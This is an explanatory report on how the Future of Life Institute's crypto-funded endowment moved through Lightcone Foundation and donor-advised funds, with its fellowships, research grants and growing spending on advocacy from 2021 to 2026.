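Lightcone's $10 million grant in 2022 went into a donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone told the IRS that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. It added $8.5 million in 2023 and $2.25 million in 2024, according to Kindora. FLI had given the same foundation $10 million in 2021 for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". If that grant also went into a donor-advised fund, Lightcone and FLI had put a total of $30.75 million into such funds there by the end of 2024.

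The public can see this money go into a sponsor's fund but cannot tell which grants it later funds, because the sponsor's tax return lists the grants from all its funds together, without showing which fund paid for each one.

FLI has also used the same sponsor more openly. In 2024 it sent the sponsor $2.47 million for "sponsored projects" and named them in its tax return. They included Encode, a youth-led AI policy group; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and The Elders, a group of former world leaders.

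### How one gift can cost a charity its status

To remain a public charity, FLI had to show that a third of its support came from the public, or find another route. In the five years to 2021, its donations and investment income came to $681.0 million. Under the 2% cap on each donor, $13.6 million of Buterin's gift would count. Everyone else had given about $12.5 million. Even if all of it counted, FLI's public support would have been

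($12.5 million + $13.6 million) ÷ $681.0 million = 3.8%

A charity that falls short of the one-third threshold for public support can sometimes qualify with 10% if it shows in other ways that it depends on the public, but FLI would have fallen short of 10% too.

FLI had a good case for excluding Buterin's tokens from the calculation as an unusual gift, but that would have fixed only part of the problem because FLI was now funding itself from its investments. In 2022, it earned about 200 times as much from dividends and interest as it received in donations.

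GiveRadar, a donation website, lists FLI under section 509(a)(2) of the tax code. A charity fails that section's own test if more than a third of its support comes from investments, and one that fails two years running generally becomes a private foundation. Excluding Buterin's gift, investment income made up about 40% of FLI's support in the five years to 2022 and 36% in the five years to 2023.

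FLI seems to have changed category instead. Its auditors now classify it under section 509(a)(3) as a supporting organisation, which does not have to pass a public support test. GiveRadar's listing is probably out of date.

FLF still has to pass a public support test, because a supporting organisation needs a public charity to support. Lightcone's return describes FLF as a charity with broad public support, though all of FLF's donations in 2022 came from FLI. The IRS gives new charities five years to find more donors, so FLF would not have to show that it passes until 2027. If it failed, FLI and Lightcone would have to support another public charity or become private foundations. FLF could avoid this by raising money from more people, or by arguing that FLI's founding grant was itself an unusual gift.

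### Reasons for the structure

Charities can have ordinary, lawful reasons to split up like this. Private foundations pay a penalty tax on any money they spend on lobbying, so as a private foundation FLI would have had to give up much of its campaigning for AI laws. Keeping the reserves in a separate organisation also protects them if somebody sues FLI, and Lightcone can fund several related projects from one pool of investments. In 2023 and 2024, Lightcone made nine grants totalling $46.0 million. FLI received $25.3 million, and Improve the News, a news project that Tegmark founded, received $8.0 million. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which shares some costs with FLI, received $1.9 million.

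With a donor-advised fund, the sponsor handles the paperwork, which is a great help with grants to other countries. A small charity has also generally been able to count all the money it receives from a sponsor as public support, whereas a large grant directly from Lightcone could push it towards failing the public support test.

Lightcone spent $34.1 million, apparently in 2024. That was about a fifth of its assets and almost four times what the 5% payout rule would have required of a private foundation its size, so avoiding the rule does not look like a motive.

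Readers cannot trace the money from FLI's website alone. FLI wrote there that its income from "individual and new donors" in 2024 was $85,000 and that it covered the rest of its spending "out of our endowment". For 2025, FLI changed the wording to "funds functioning as an endowment". FLI does not mention Lightcone in either version of the page.

FLI does name Lightcone in the German parliament's lobby register. Its entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists about €20.2 million from Lightcone out of €20.3 million in donations for 2024. The June 2026 update lists about €38.5 million from Lightcone for 2025, again almost all of the donations FLI received. FLI described the money as an unrestricted donation in both years. Its July 2023 entry, which covered the year of the large transfers, carries a notice that FLI had withheld some information.

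FLI treated the same kind of grant differently in its entry in the EU's register. According to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a conservative research group, FLI reported 2023 income of $624,714 there, of which $600,000 came from one person. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* put its donations that year at $4,874,714. The difference is $4.25 million, the amount of Lightcone's grant. FLI had evidently counted the grant as a donation in its accounts and as a withdrawal from its own endowment in the EU register. Both descriptions are defensible, since Lightcone is legally a separate charity but is run by FLI's directors. However, the EU entry does not mention Lightcone.

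### Lightcone's grants back to FLI

The table compares Lightcone's grants with everything else that people and organisations gave to FLI.

| Year | From Lightcone | From everyone else | Lightcone's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 | 87% |
| 2024 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 | 99.6% |
| 2025 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 | 99.9% |

FLI received the first two grants as investments and sold most of those investments to pay its bills. The 2025 grant seems to have arrived in cash. In 2023, FLI also gave Lightcone another $6.5 million, more than it got back from Lightcone that year.

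FLI itself had only $4.3 million in net assets at the end of 2025, about five weeks' spending at that year's rate. If Lightcone stopped funding it, FLI would have to cut back almost at once. Lightcone is unlikely to do so while the two boards have nearly the same members, but it now formally decides how fast to spend Buterin's money.

### What FLI has spent each year

FLI's total for 2022 is misleading because most of it was money transferred to other holders. The next table, in millions of dollars, shows the grants to Lightcone and FLF, and the $180.9 million with no listed recipient, separately from the rest.

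| Year | To Lightcone and FLF | No listed recipient | Other grants | FLI's own work and running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| 2022 | 187.6 | 180.9 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 379.0 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 16.3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 17.4 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 46.2 |

Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals. Excluding the two columns of transfers, FLI spent about $100 million over the five years, nearly half of it in 2025. That total is slightly too high because the 2021 grants include the $10 million that went to Silicon Valley Community Foundation. But the 2022 figure might be too low if some of the unlisted money paid for ordinary grants.

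FLI's spending on its own work grew every year, with a much larger increase in 2025. That year, grants more than tripled and other costs nearly doubled as FLI expanded its advertising and policy work.

### Why $665.8 million is the wrong figure now

The tokens probably sold for between $420 million and $540 million, so FLI never had $665.8 million to spend, although journalists and critics still sometimes describe its endowment as that size. FLI then lost $150.8 million in the markets and gave most of what remained to other organisations. The table gives the last known balance of each place that holds, or may hold, the money.

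| Holder | Last known amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $174.4 million | Probably end of 2024 |
| FLF | $25.0 million | End of 2022 |
| FLI | $4.3 million | End of 2025 |
| Funds at Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $30.75 million paid in, balance unpublished | 2021 to 2024 |
| Holder unknown | $180.9 million granted, balance unknown | 2022 |

The balances in the first three rows add up to about $204 million. They come from different years, and FLF has surely spent some of its share since 2022. Adding the whole $180.9 million would bring the total to about $385 million, assuming its holder has spent none of it and earned nothing on it.

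Kindora dates Lightcone's $174.4 million to 2026, which cannot be right, because the grants under that date include those FLI received in 2023 and 2024. The same page lists $34.1 million of spending, which fits 2024 but is too small for 2025, when FLI alone received $45.2 million.

If that date is correct, Lightcone's assets grew by $26.7 million in two years even though it gave away $46.0 million and received only $6.5 million from FLI. Investment returns of about 22% a year would explain this growth without a large new donation. Such returns are plausible, since US shares returned about 25% in each of those years and Lightcone had most of its money in publicly traded securities, but a large donation is also possible.

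### How long the money could last

If Lightcone started 2025 with $174.4 million, earned 5% a year, and paid FLI $45.2 million at the end of each year, it would have $137.9 million left at the end of 2025, $99.6 million at the end of 2026, $59.4 million at the end of 2027, and $17.2 million at the end of 2028. It could then pay only about 40% of the 2029 grant, so the money would last 4.4 years, until the spring of 2029.

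Lightcone also funds other groups. In 2023 and 2024 it gave them an average of $10.3 million a year, including its payments into the donor-advised fund. The second row of the table shows the result if this giving continues at that rate. The third row uses the same rate but adds the $180.9 million, as though Lightcone could draw on all of it.

| Years from January 2025 | No return | 5% a year | 8% a year |
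|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone funds only FLI | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Lightcone also funds others | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| The same, with the unlisted money added | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

Almost two of these years have already passed. Under the assumptions in the first two rows, Lightcone runs out of money between early 2028 and late 2029. The assumed rate of return makes little difference because Lightcone is spending its capital so quickly that little is left to invest. The result depends far more on whether the unlisted $180.9 million still exists and whether FLI's directors can decide how it is used.

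Spending in 2025 may turn out to be unusual. If Lightcone spent $34.1 million a year on all its grants and costs, as it did in 2024, and earned a 5% return, its money would last about six years. Another year of 22% growth would also have replaced most of what FLI took in 2025. But at a 5% return, Lightcone could pay out only $8.7 million a year without using up its capital. To pay FLI $45.2 million a year forever, it would need about $904 million, more than the paper value of Buterin's tokens on the day FLI booked them.

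## 2021 to 2026: fellowships and research grants

FLI promised the first $25 million of its new money on 2 July 2021, when Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, announced a multi-year grant programme to reduce existential risk. She credited the programme to Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". The people who bought FLI's tokens did supply the dollars, though most of them presumably bought the tokens as an investment. The programme was about 5% of what the tokens probably sold for.

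The program would fund projects, mostly research, through Shiba Inu Grants, and people, from pupils at summer schools to postdoctoral researchers, through Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. Besides AI, FLI's longer announcement covered nuclear war, engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and media bias that feeds nationalism. FLI reasoned that anything that damages cooperation between countries makes the largest risks worse. It would pay in dollars, not SHIB, and would not accept unsolicited applications.

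FLI has not published a running total for the programme. Working out how much of the $25 million it has paid means adding up individual awards, and FLI has not given amounts for many of them. FLI has also described the programme in different ways. In a podcast episode about the $25 million, it called the programme an AI existential safety programme. A year later, it presented a call for research on nuclear war as part of its "broader grant program", presumably the same one.

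### Where the 2021 grants went

FLI granted $13.4 million to US organisations in 2021, separately from the programme's first competition, which had no winners until 2022. Intellispect lists three recipients. Silicon Valley Community Foundation got $10 million, Improve the News got $3.25 million for "improved truth-finding tools", and The Future Society, a policy group, got $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. FLI also paid $103,000 to individuals in the US and $50,000 to recipients abroad.

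Three quarters of the money therefore went to a foundation that would pass it on later, and most of the rest went to a news project that FLI's president founded. FLI's *2021 Grants* describes the payments to Improve the News and The Future Society as general support. It also mentions money for a pilot of the conservation project Wise Ancestors. That project is not among the three recipients, so its money may have come from the fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

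### What FLI means by AI existential safety

The fellowships are for research on "AI existential safety", which FLI defines in *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The definition covers analysis of how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and which kinds of research would make one less likely. It also covers technical work that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels".

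A project's purpose matters as much as its subject. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, qualifies to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system might behave catastrophically in new situations. Work on giving AI systems safe goals qualifies if it removes their incentive to deceive their overseers or gather resources. FLI values work on preventing self-driving car crashes and on removing discrimination from software that predicts reoffending, but neither automatically falls within the fellowship's scope. FLI also excludes research that only makes AI more capable. Applicants can still propose any of these as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk, so selection depends a good deal on how well they argue the connection.

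### Who can apply and what they receive

PhD fellowships are open to people applying for doctoral programmes and to existing students who would otherwise have no funding for this kind of research. FLI pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, adjusted elsewhere. Fellows also get $10,000 for travel, computing and other research costs. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes this as part of the annual funding. FLI refunds shortlisted applicants' fees for up to five PhD applications.

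Postdoctoral fellows receive $80,000 a year and the same research fund, according to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The first postdoctoral award was for three years, but FLI could end it after any year of unsatisfactory progress. According to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, applicants can come from any country but need a mentor at the host institution who commits in writing to support the research. PhD students also need a supportive supervisor. Requiring a mentor or supervisor gives FLI some assurance that somebody competent will oversee the work, but it also favours topics that university departments already recognise.

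Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, reported that a panel of 25 outside academics chose the first nine fellows from almost 100 applications.

FLI now requires fellows to donate half their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, if they join a company that is racing to build AI at least as capable as humans and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The rule covers jobs taken within two years of finishing the fellowship, and FLI and the fellow must agree on the charity. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and considers joining them harmful to humanity, even on a safety team. Jones did not mention this condition when he set out the terms in 2022, so FLI probably added it later.

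The condition serves FLI's stated aim of a research community without financial conflicts of interest. But the same companies employ many of the people who work on AI safety, so the condition may put off strong applicants who want to keep the option of working there.

### The fellows

| Class | PhD fellows | Their universities | Postdoctoral fellows | Their universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | Berkeley (4), Cambridge, ETH Zurich, Max Planck Institute, MIT | 1 | Berkeley |
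| 2023 | 3 | Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon | 1 | MIT |
| 2024 | 2 | Oxford, Stanford | 2 | Oxford, one not given |
| 2025 | 2 | Berkeley, Stanford | 0 | |
| Total | 15 | | 4 | |

The class of 2022 worked mainly on making AI systems reliable. Usman Anwar studied how to infer from people's behaviour which limits they are respecting, and how to penalise a system for side effects. Johannes Treutlein studied whether a system keeps pursuing its intended goal when conditions change. Erik Jones and Alexander Pan worked on robustness, Xin Cynthia Chen on systems that learn safely by trial and error, Stephen Casper on systems that people can inspect, and Erik Jenner on aligning very powerful AI with human values. Zhijing Jin proposed to connect language models with the study of cause and effect. The postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of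 how goal-directed systems reason.

FLI appointed nine fellows in 2022, four in each of the next two years, and two in 2025. It has not explained the decline. The last calls for applications closed in November 2025 for PhD students and January 2026 for postdocs, and FLI has not listed a class of 2026. It is reassessing the programme's direction, so it took no applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for reopening.

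All 19 fellowships together cost little by the standards of Buterin's gift. If the $10,000 research fund renews each year, a PhD fellow costs $250,000 over five years before tuition, and a postdoctoral fellow costs $270,000 over three:

15 × $250,000 + 4 × $270,000 = $4.83 million

Tuition varies a lot between countries. If it averaged $50,000 a year, a high guess, the total to 2030 would be about $8.6 million. FLI runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, which may pay part of the cost.

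### What the fellows have published

FLI lists 15 papers as results of the PhD fellowships. Casper contributed to two from 2023 on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. He also wrote with Anwar and Chen about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The three were at universities in three countries, and FLI's meetings for its fellows may have helped bring them together. Yawen Duan, from the class of 2023, co-wrote a survey of alignment research.

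The other 11 papers come from a laboratory led by Jin, who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. They include studies of whether AI agents can share a resource without exhausting it, and of how later training can weaken a model's safeguards. At least one of the papers owes little to the fellowship, because it appeared at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, which had a submission deadline in May of that year, before the first fellowships began. Some of the others fit FLI's definition loosely, including one that compares content moderation across countries and another that looks for democratic or authoritarian leanings in language models.

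Ten of the 15 PhD fellows have no papers on the list, and FLI writes "No results to show yet" for the postdocs. The lists are probably out of date, since it would be very surprising if 14 researchers at leading universities had published nothing. They are a poor guide to what the fellowships achieved.

### What an evaluation would need

FLI has credited its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact" but does not appear to have published an evaluation. Other funders in the field have made little more progress on evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applications in 2024. It has published an impact report, but acknowledged in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the report had to focus on activities because it was too early to judge their effects.

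FLI could find out fairly easily how many fellows finished their degrees, what share of their research met its definition, and where they were working two and five years later. Citations would give a rough idea of whether other researchers used their papers. Knowing whether a paper led an AI company or a government to change its practice would be more useful, but somebody would have to trace each case by hand.

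None of this would show what effect the fellowships had. Strong computer science departments usually pay their PhD students anyway, through teaching or a supervisor's grants. A student already admitted to Berkeley might have done the same research without FLI, in which case the fellowship saved Berkeley money and perhaps gave the student more freedom.

The natural comparison group is the applicants the panel ranked just below the winners. They were interested in the same subject and had similar records, so a difference in what they did later would be better evidence of an effect. This comparison would require FLI to have kept the panel's rankings and to track applicants it rejected.

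Even then, 19 fellows is a small sample. For example, 15 of them might still be working on AI safety after five years, compared with 10 of 19 runners-up. If the fellowships made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. To reach a firm conclusion, FLI would have to pool its data with other funders or look closely at individual careers.

### Research on nuclear war

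Among FLI's open calls with published winners, the largest on a single scientific question was about the effects of nuclear war. FLI had decided that Russia's war in Ukraine made up-to-date evidence urgent, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). It offered at least $3 million for projects of up to three years and expected most awards to be between $100,000 and $500,000. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially and rated them by expected scientific impact per dollar. Universities could add no more than 15% for overheads, far less than many US universities charge the government.

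The main scientific question is how severe a nuclear winter would be. Burning cities could send enough smoke into the stratosphere, above the weather, to block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Predictions of the severity rely on a chain of estimates, so an early error affects the final result. For example, smoke that stays low washes out in the rain within days or weeks, so a model that overestimates how much smoke reaches the stratosphere will also overestimate the famine.

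FLI's *Nuclear War Research* describes ten funded projects, which between them cover most of this chain:

| Link in the chain | Projects | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and direct deaths | 2 | Open software for building war scenarios and sharing lists of targets |
| Fires | 1 | A model of how fire spreads through a city and how high the smoke rises |
| Smoke | 1 | The effect of particles other than soot, which earlier studies left out |
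| Climate | 1 | Three wars in a detailed climate model, one with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized bombs |
| Ozone and ultraviolet light | 2 | The damage that chemicals from burning plastic would do to the ozone layer |
| Food | 3 | Better estimates of crop losses from frost and flooding |

Christian Folberth's team at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria received $462,024 to run a large set of crop models, according to FLI's award page, *Advanced ensemble projections for indirect impacts of nuclear war in global food systems*. Kindora lists another $619,861 for university research on nuclear war, which FLI paid through CAF America, a charity that passes American donations to other countries. If all ten awards were within the expected range, the programme cost between the promised $3 million and $5 million.

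Some applicants seem to have had a good idea of what they would find. One team planned to improve how three crop models handle cold and waterlogged soil, and wrote in its proposal that the conclusions would provide evidence of nuclear war's "catastrophic" effects. The team had reason to expect worse results, because the models were built to study warming and drought and may underestimate frost damage. But a funder that wants a reliable answer should also support people who doubt the earlier estimates. The smoke and climate projects come closest to this, since both teams promised to compare their results with those of previous studies.

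### One award from call to result

On 6 August 2022, FLI gave its Future of Life Award to eight people, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, for discovering and publicising nuclear winter. Tallinn funds the award, worth $50,000 per person. FLI then opened its research call, took short outlines until 15 November, and invited the best applicants to send full proposals by 19 February 2023. On 22 May, FLI announced $500,000 for Robock's project in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* (2023).

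Robock's group had recently estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Most would starve. The group had used one climate model, one crop model and one model of fisheries, so a flaw in any of them could have distorted the results. It planned to use FLI's money to work with other teams and run several climate and crop models. It would also account for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, trade, and farmers switching to other crops. The group also promised software that nuclear states could use to calculate how many civilians their war plans would kill.

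FLI's page for the award still gives only the proposal and no results, and the 2 billion and 5 billion figures there predate the grant. The three-year limit suggests that the work should have finished around the middle of 2026. Judging what the grant achieved would require knowing whether the software exists, whether any government has tried it, and how much the death estimates changed once the group used more than one model.

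It would still be hard to say how much of the result was due to FLI. Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)* records a three-year, $3 million grant in April 2020 for work by Robock and his colleague Brian Toon, six times what FLI gave Robock. That money would have run out about when FLI's arrived. FLI may have kept an established group from shrinking, which is useful but different from starting a new line of research.

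FLI was also funding a scientist to test a theory for which it had just honoured him. Few people study this subject, so some overlap was probably unavoidable, and outside reviewers offered some protection. FLI has not published the reviewers' names or scores. A group of funders that includes Carnegie Corporation of New York and Longview Philanthropy has since been more open about its own call for nuclear research. Carnegie published data on who applied and how the group selected the winners, who include a University of Wisconsin–Madison team awarded $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war.

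### Sixteen small grants on AI and the world's problems

In early 2024, FLI invited papers on how AI might affect the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 that include ending extreme poverty. It also invited papers on how to design global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. FLI chose 16 winners from 130 entrants in 39 countries (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Each received $15,000, for a total of $240,000, which is slightly less than one PhD fellowship costs before tuition.

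Ten of the awards concerned the development goals. They included work by Nicholas Ngepah in South Africa and Patrick Owoche in Kenya on deaths in childbirth, by Andrés García-Suaza in Colombia on jobs and poverty, and by Surekha Tetali in India on coping with extreme heat. Most applications on this subject came from the Global South, according to FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

The six papers on institutions differed on how much a world body should control. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed an international AI agency and a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Justin Bullock of the University of Washington wanted a global agency to manage AGI projects. José Villalobos Ruiz of the Institute for Law & AI worked on a treaty that would ban misaligned AGI. Joshua Tan of Metagov preferred a network of publicly funded laboratories. Katharina Zuegel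 of the Forum on Information and Democracy suggested a "Fair Trade" scheme for AI, and Joel Christoph of the European University Institute proposed an international regulator.

These grants have the clearest record of delivery of any FLI research programme, because most of the papers are on its website. FLI has not reported whether any government or international body has used the papers. A readable paper by someone who knows the local conditions may be as much as FLI could reasonably expect from each $15,000 grant.

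### AI and the concentration of power

Later in 2024, FLI opened a larger call for proposals on how to stop AI from concentrating wealth and political power in a few hands. It offered $1 million to $4 million in total, expected each project to cost $100,000 to $500,000, and again used confidential outside reviewers. FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists 13 awards, without amounts beside the project summaries.

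The winners use very different methods. CalMatters and The Markup, two news organisations, are investigating who controls AI development and tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign donations. OpenMined is building a system in which publishers keep control of their data and receive payment each time an AI company queries it. The Institute for Security and Technology is working out when US competition authorities should take national security into account in cases against AI companies. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, will simulate online discussions to test defences against manipulation by AI.

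The Center for AI Safety will use its award to run its own call for proposals on safeguards that people cannot remove from freely downloadable models. Another team is developing an index of how AI concentrates power under every type of government, including mature democracies. The index will be useful only if others adopt it. The journalism and legal analysis projects should produce visible results soonest.

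Adding up the four calls and the fellowships gives a rough answer to how much FLI has promised through open competition.

| Programme | Awards | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| PhD and postdoctoral fellowships | 19 | $4.8 million to $8.6 million |
| Effects of nuclear war | 10 | $3 million to $5 million |
| AI and the development goals | 10 | $150,000 |
| Global institutions for AI | 6 | $90,000 |
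| Concentration of power | 13 | $1.3 million to $4 million |

The total is between about $9 million and $18 million, some of it not due until 2030. The table omits a separate PhD fellowship in US–China AI governance. Unless that programme was much larger than the technical fellowships, FLI has promised less than $25 million through competitions in the five years since it announced that sum. It may have counted other grants towards the $25 million.

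### Grants to research organisations

In 2023 FLI committed more money to organisations it picked individually than to winners of its competitions. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 such grants totalling $8.6 million. The largest was $1.86 million for FAR AI, which takes on safety research that is too big for universities and not profitable enough for companies. The Alignment Research Center got $1.4 million for a team that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities. That team soon became METR, now a leading independent evaluator of AI models, though FLI was only one of its funders. Redwood Research received $500,000 for technical work on alignment, and the University of California, Berkeley, received $600,000 to train graduate students in AI policy.

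FLI's accounts for 2023 show only $2.7 million in grants to organisations other than Lightcone. At least $5.9 million of the $8.6 million must therefore have been paid from another source or in another year. FLI calls the amounts "recommended", the word that donors use for grants from a donor-advised fund. Under its terms for the power-concentration call, FLI may pay grants through "one of its donor advised funds", which confirms that it has more than one.

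FLI's accounts and tax returns therefore understate its support for research. Lightcone put $8.5 million into its fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023, close to the total of the 16 grants, though the match could be a coincidence. The $180.9 million that FLI gave to an unlisted recipient in 2022 could also be paying for research. That would also explain why two grants FLI announced for 2022, $1 million each to the Foresight Institute and the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, are missing from lists based on its tax return.

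FLI's 2024 grants included $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for an 18-month study of how AI affects nuclear, biological and cyber risks. The University of Virginia received $109,564 for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of advanced AI. FLI also funded advocacy and media groups.

### Research spending compared with the endowment

The next table shows estimates of how much FLI provided for research each year. They include the named research grants, the fellows' stipends and research funds, and about $1.3 million a year for nuclear research from 2023. They exclude tuition and grants for advocacy, outreach and general policy work. The lower percentage for 2023 and 2024 assumes that the unlisted $180.9 million still exists.

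| Year | Estimated research money | Known reserves | Research as a share of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.9 million | $537 million | 0.4% |
| 2023 | $8.7 million | $184 million | 2.4% to 4.7% |
| 2024 | $4.2 million | $204 million | 1.1% to 2.0% |

The reserves for 2022 and 2023 are those at the start of each year, and those for 2024 are the last known balances. FLI publishes only selected grants for some years, so the true grant totals are probably higher, especially for 2022, but the omissions would have to be large to change the general picture. Research received about $15 million over these three years, a tenth of what FLI lost on its investments in 2022 alone.

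Caution made sense at first. FLI had four employees at the end of 2021, according to Intellispect, and could not have vetted proposals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A rush of money into a small field can also attract weak projects or draw good researchers away from better projects. FLI argues that its reserves give it stability and independence, and it needs to be sure it can support a PhD student for five years. If it had committed everything in 2021, it would also have had nothing left for the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which was new in 2023.

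These arguments justify holding some money back, but not obviously this much. A reserve of $9 million would cover every fellowship FLI has awarded to date. By August 2022, FLI had about 20 staff. It is strange that FLI described the field as short of money in each of its annual reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 while holding a large part of its own money in shares.

The stronger reason to spend quickly is that research takes a long time to have an effect. A student who started a five-year fellowship in 2022 finishes in 2027. Jin, from the first class, already leads a laboratory and trains others, and a later start would have delayed both. If FLI is right about how fast and how dangerously AI is advancing, some of the research it could fund in the 2030s will come too late.

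A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If FLI invests $1 million at 5% a year, it has $1.28 million after five years. Suppose research costs the same then and is just as useful, unless the important decisions about AI have already been made. Waiting then pays off only if the chance of being too late is below 22%, because

$1.28 million × (1 − 0.22) ≈ $1 million

Other assumptions would change the threshold. AI tools may make research much cheaper, which favours waiting. New funders may take up the best projects, which makes early money more valuable. Investments can also fall, as FLI's did in 2022.

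Whether FLI gave out its money too slowly depends largely on the quality of the applications it rejected. It funded about 9% of applicants in the first fellowship round and 12% of entrants in the two small calls of 2024. If the reviewers thought most of the others were poor, FLI was right to wait for better ones, but if they turned down dozens of good proposals because the budget was too small, FLI was too slow. The reviewers' scores would help settle this, but FLI has not released them.

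FLI has since started to spend faster. Its total grants rose to $26.7 million in 2025, according to its audited accounts, which do not list research grants separately. In 2026, it stopped taking applications for the fellowships.

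## 2023 to 2026: spending on policy, media and public campaigns

FLI spent six times as much on marketing in 2025 as in 2023. Over the same period it began paying trade unions, religious groups, parents' organisations and film-makers to talk about AI, and in 2026 it bought television advertisements in five US states. Lightcone provided nearly all of FLI's income in 2024 and 2025, so Buterin's tokens paid for most of this work, which he later objected to.

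### Spending by category

The table, in millions of dollars, combines FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 with its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Type of spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
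| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Travel and events | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

The 2023 grants figure includes $6.5 million that went to Lightcone, which makes grants appear to dip in 2024. Without that transfer, grants rose tenfold in two years. Grants account for about two thirds of the extra money FLI spent in 2025, and marketing for about a seventh.

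Marketing, which made up an eighth of FLI's spending in 2025, is the only line in the accounts that is plainly all publicity. Most of the other lines mix advocacy with other work, and the accounts alone do not separate the two. The tax return for 2024, which Siviq reproduces, helps to separate them for some lines.

Take legal and professional fees. The $2,032,368 that FLI spent in 2024 matches five entries on its tax return to the dollar:

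| Professional fees in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Consulting | $1,488,598 |
| Lobbying | $277,827 |
| Legal advice | $144,247 |
| Human resources | $112,598 |
| Investment management | $9,098 |

Lobbying was 14% of the line, and consulting, which could be for anything, was 73%. Payroll is harder to divide, because many staff may have worked partly on policy and publicity. FLI's directors of policy, US policy and communications cost it $608,000 in 2024, or 17% of the payroll, but other staff also did such work. Adding that $608,000 to the marketing and lobbying costs gives $2.7 million, or 16% of FLI's spending that year. The true figure for advocacy must be a good deal higher, because this total leaves out all grants, consultants and other staff.

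The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used to treat "contracts and awards" as grant-making. An earlier version of its 2023 accounts, which it also filed in Germany, listed $9.86 million in grants. In the later version, FLI moved $657,760 of this to contracts and awards, so the same payment can count as a grant in one document and as FLI's own work in another.

FLI's largest contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, which received $1.45 million for work described as research on securing the computers that run AI. The communications firm Bryson Gillette received $1.12 million, the law firm Dentons $439,130 for "strategic and lobbying consulting", and Worldview Studio $425,750 for design and multimedia. FLI also spent $1.57 million on policy work in Europe and $852,000 on communications there. It did not divide its American costs in this way.

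### The grants of 2024

Siviq's copy of the return names every US organisation that received a grant from FLI in 2024.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,470,096 | Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and research on nuclear war |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | $1,500,000 | General support |
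| Federation of American Scientists | $750,000 | AI's effect on global risks |
| CAF America | $619,861 | University research on nuclear war |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $365,000 | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Foresight Institute | $247,000 | A course on imagining future worlds |
| Wise Ancestors | $169,000 | Conservation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $100,000 | "Collective action problems" |
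| Four others | $65,000 | Advocacy, research papers and a contest prize |
| Recipients abroad | $1,046,661 | Not given |
| Individuals in the US | $125,000 | Not given |

The total, $7.46 million, is $195,000 higher than in the audited accounts, which put some of these payments under contracts and awards.

Two thirds of the money cannot be classified, even with a full list of American recipients. FLI reported one sum for everything it sent through Silicon Valley Community Foundation, from Encode's policy work to research on nuclear war. IASEAI's mission combines shaping policy, promoting research and building a community, and FLI's money was for all three. The recipients of the grants abroad are not named, and the largest share of those grants, $665,111, went to sub-Saharan Africa.

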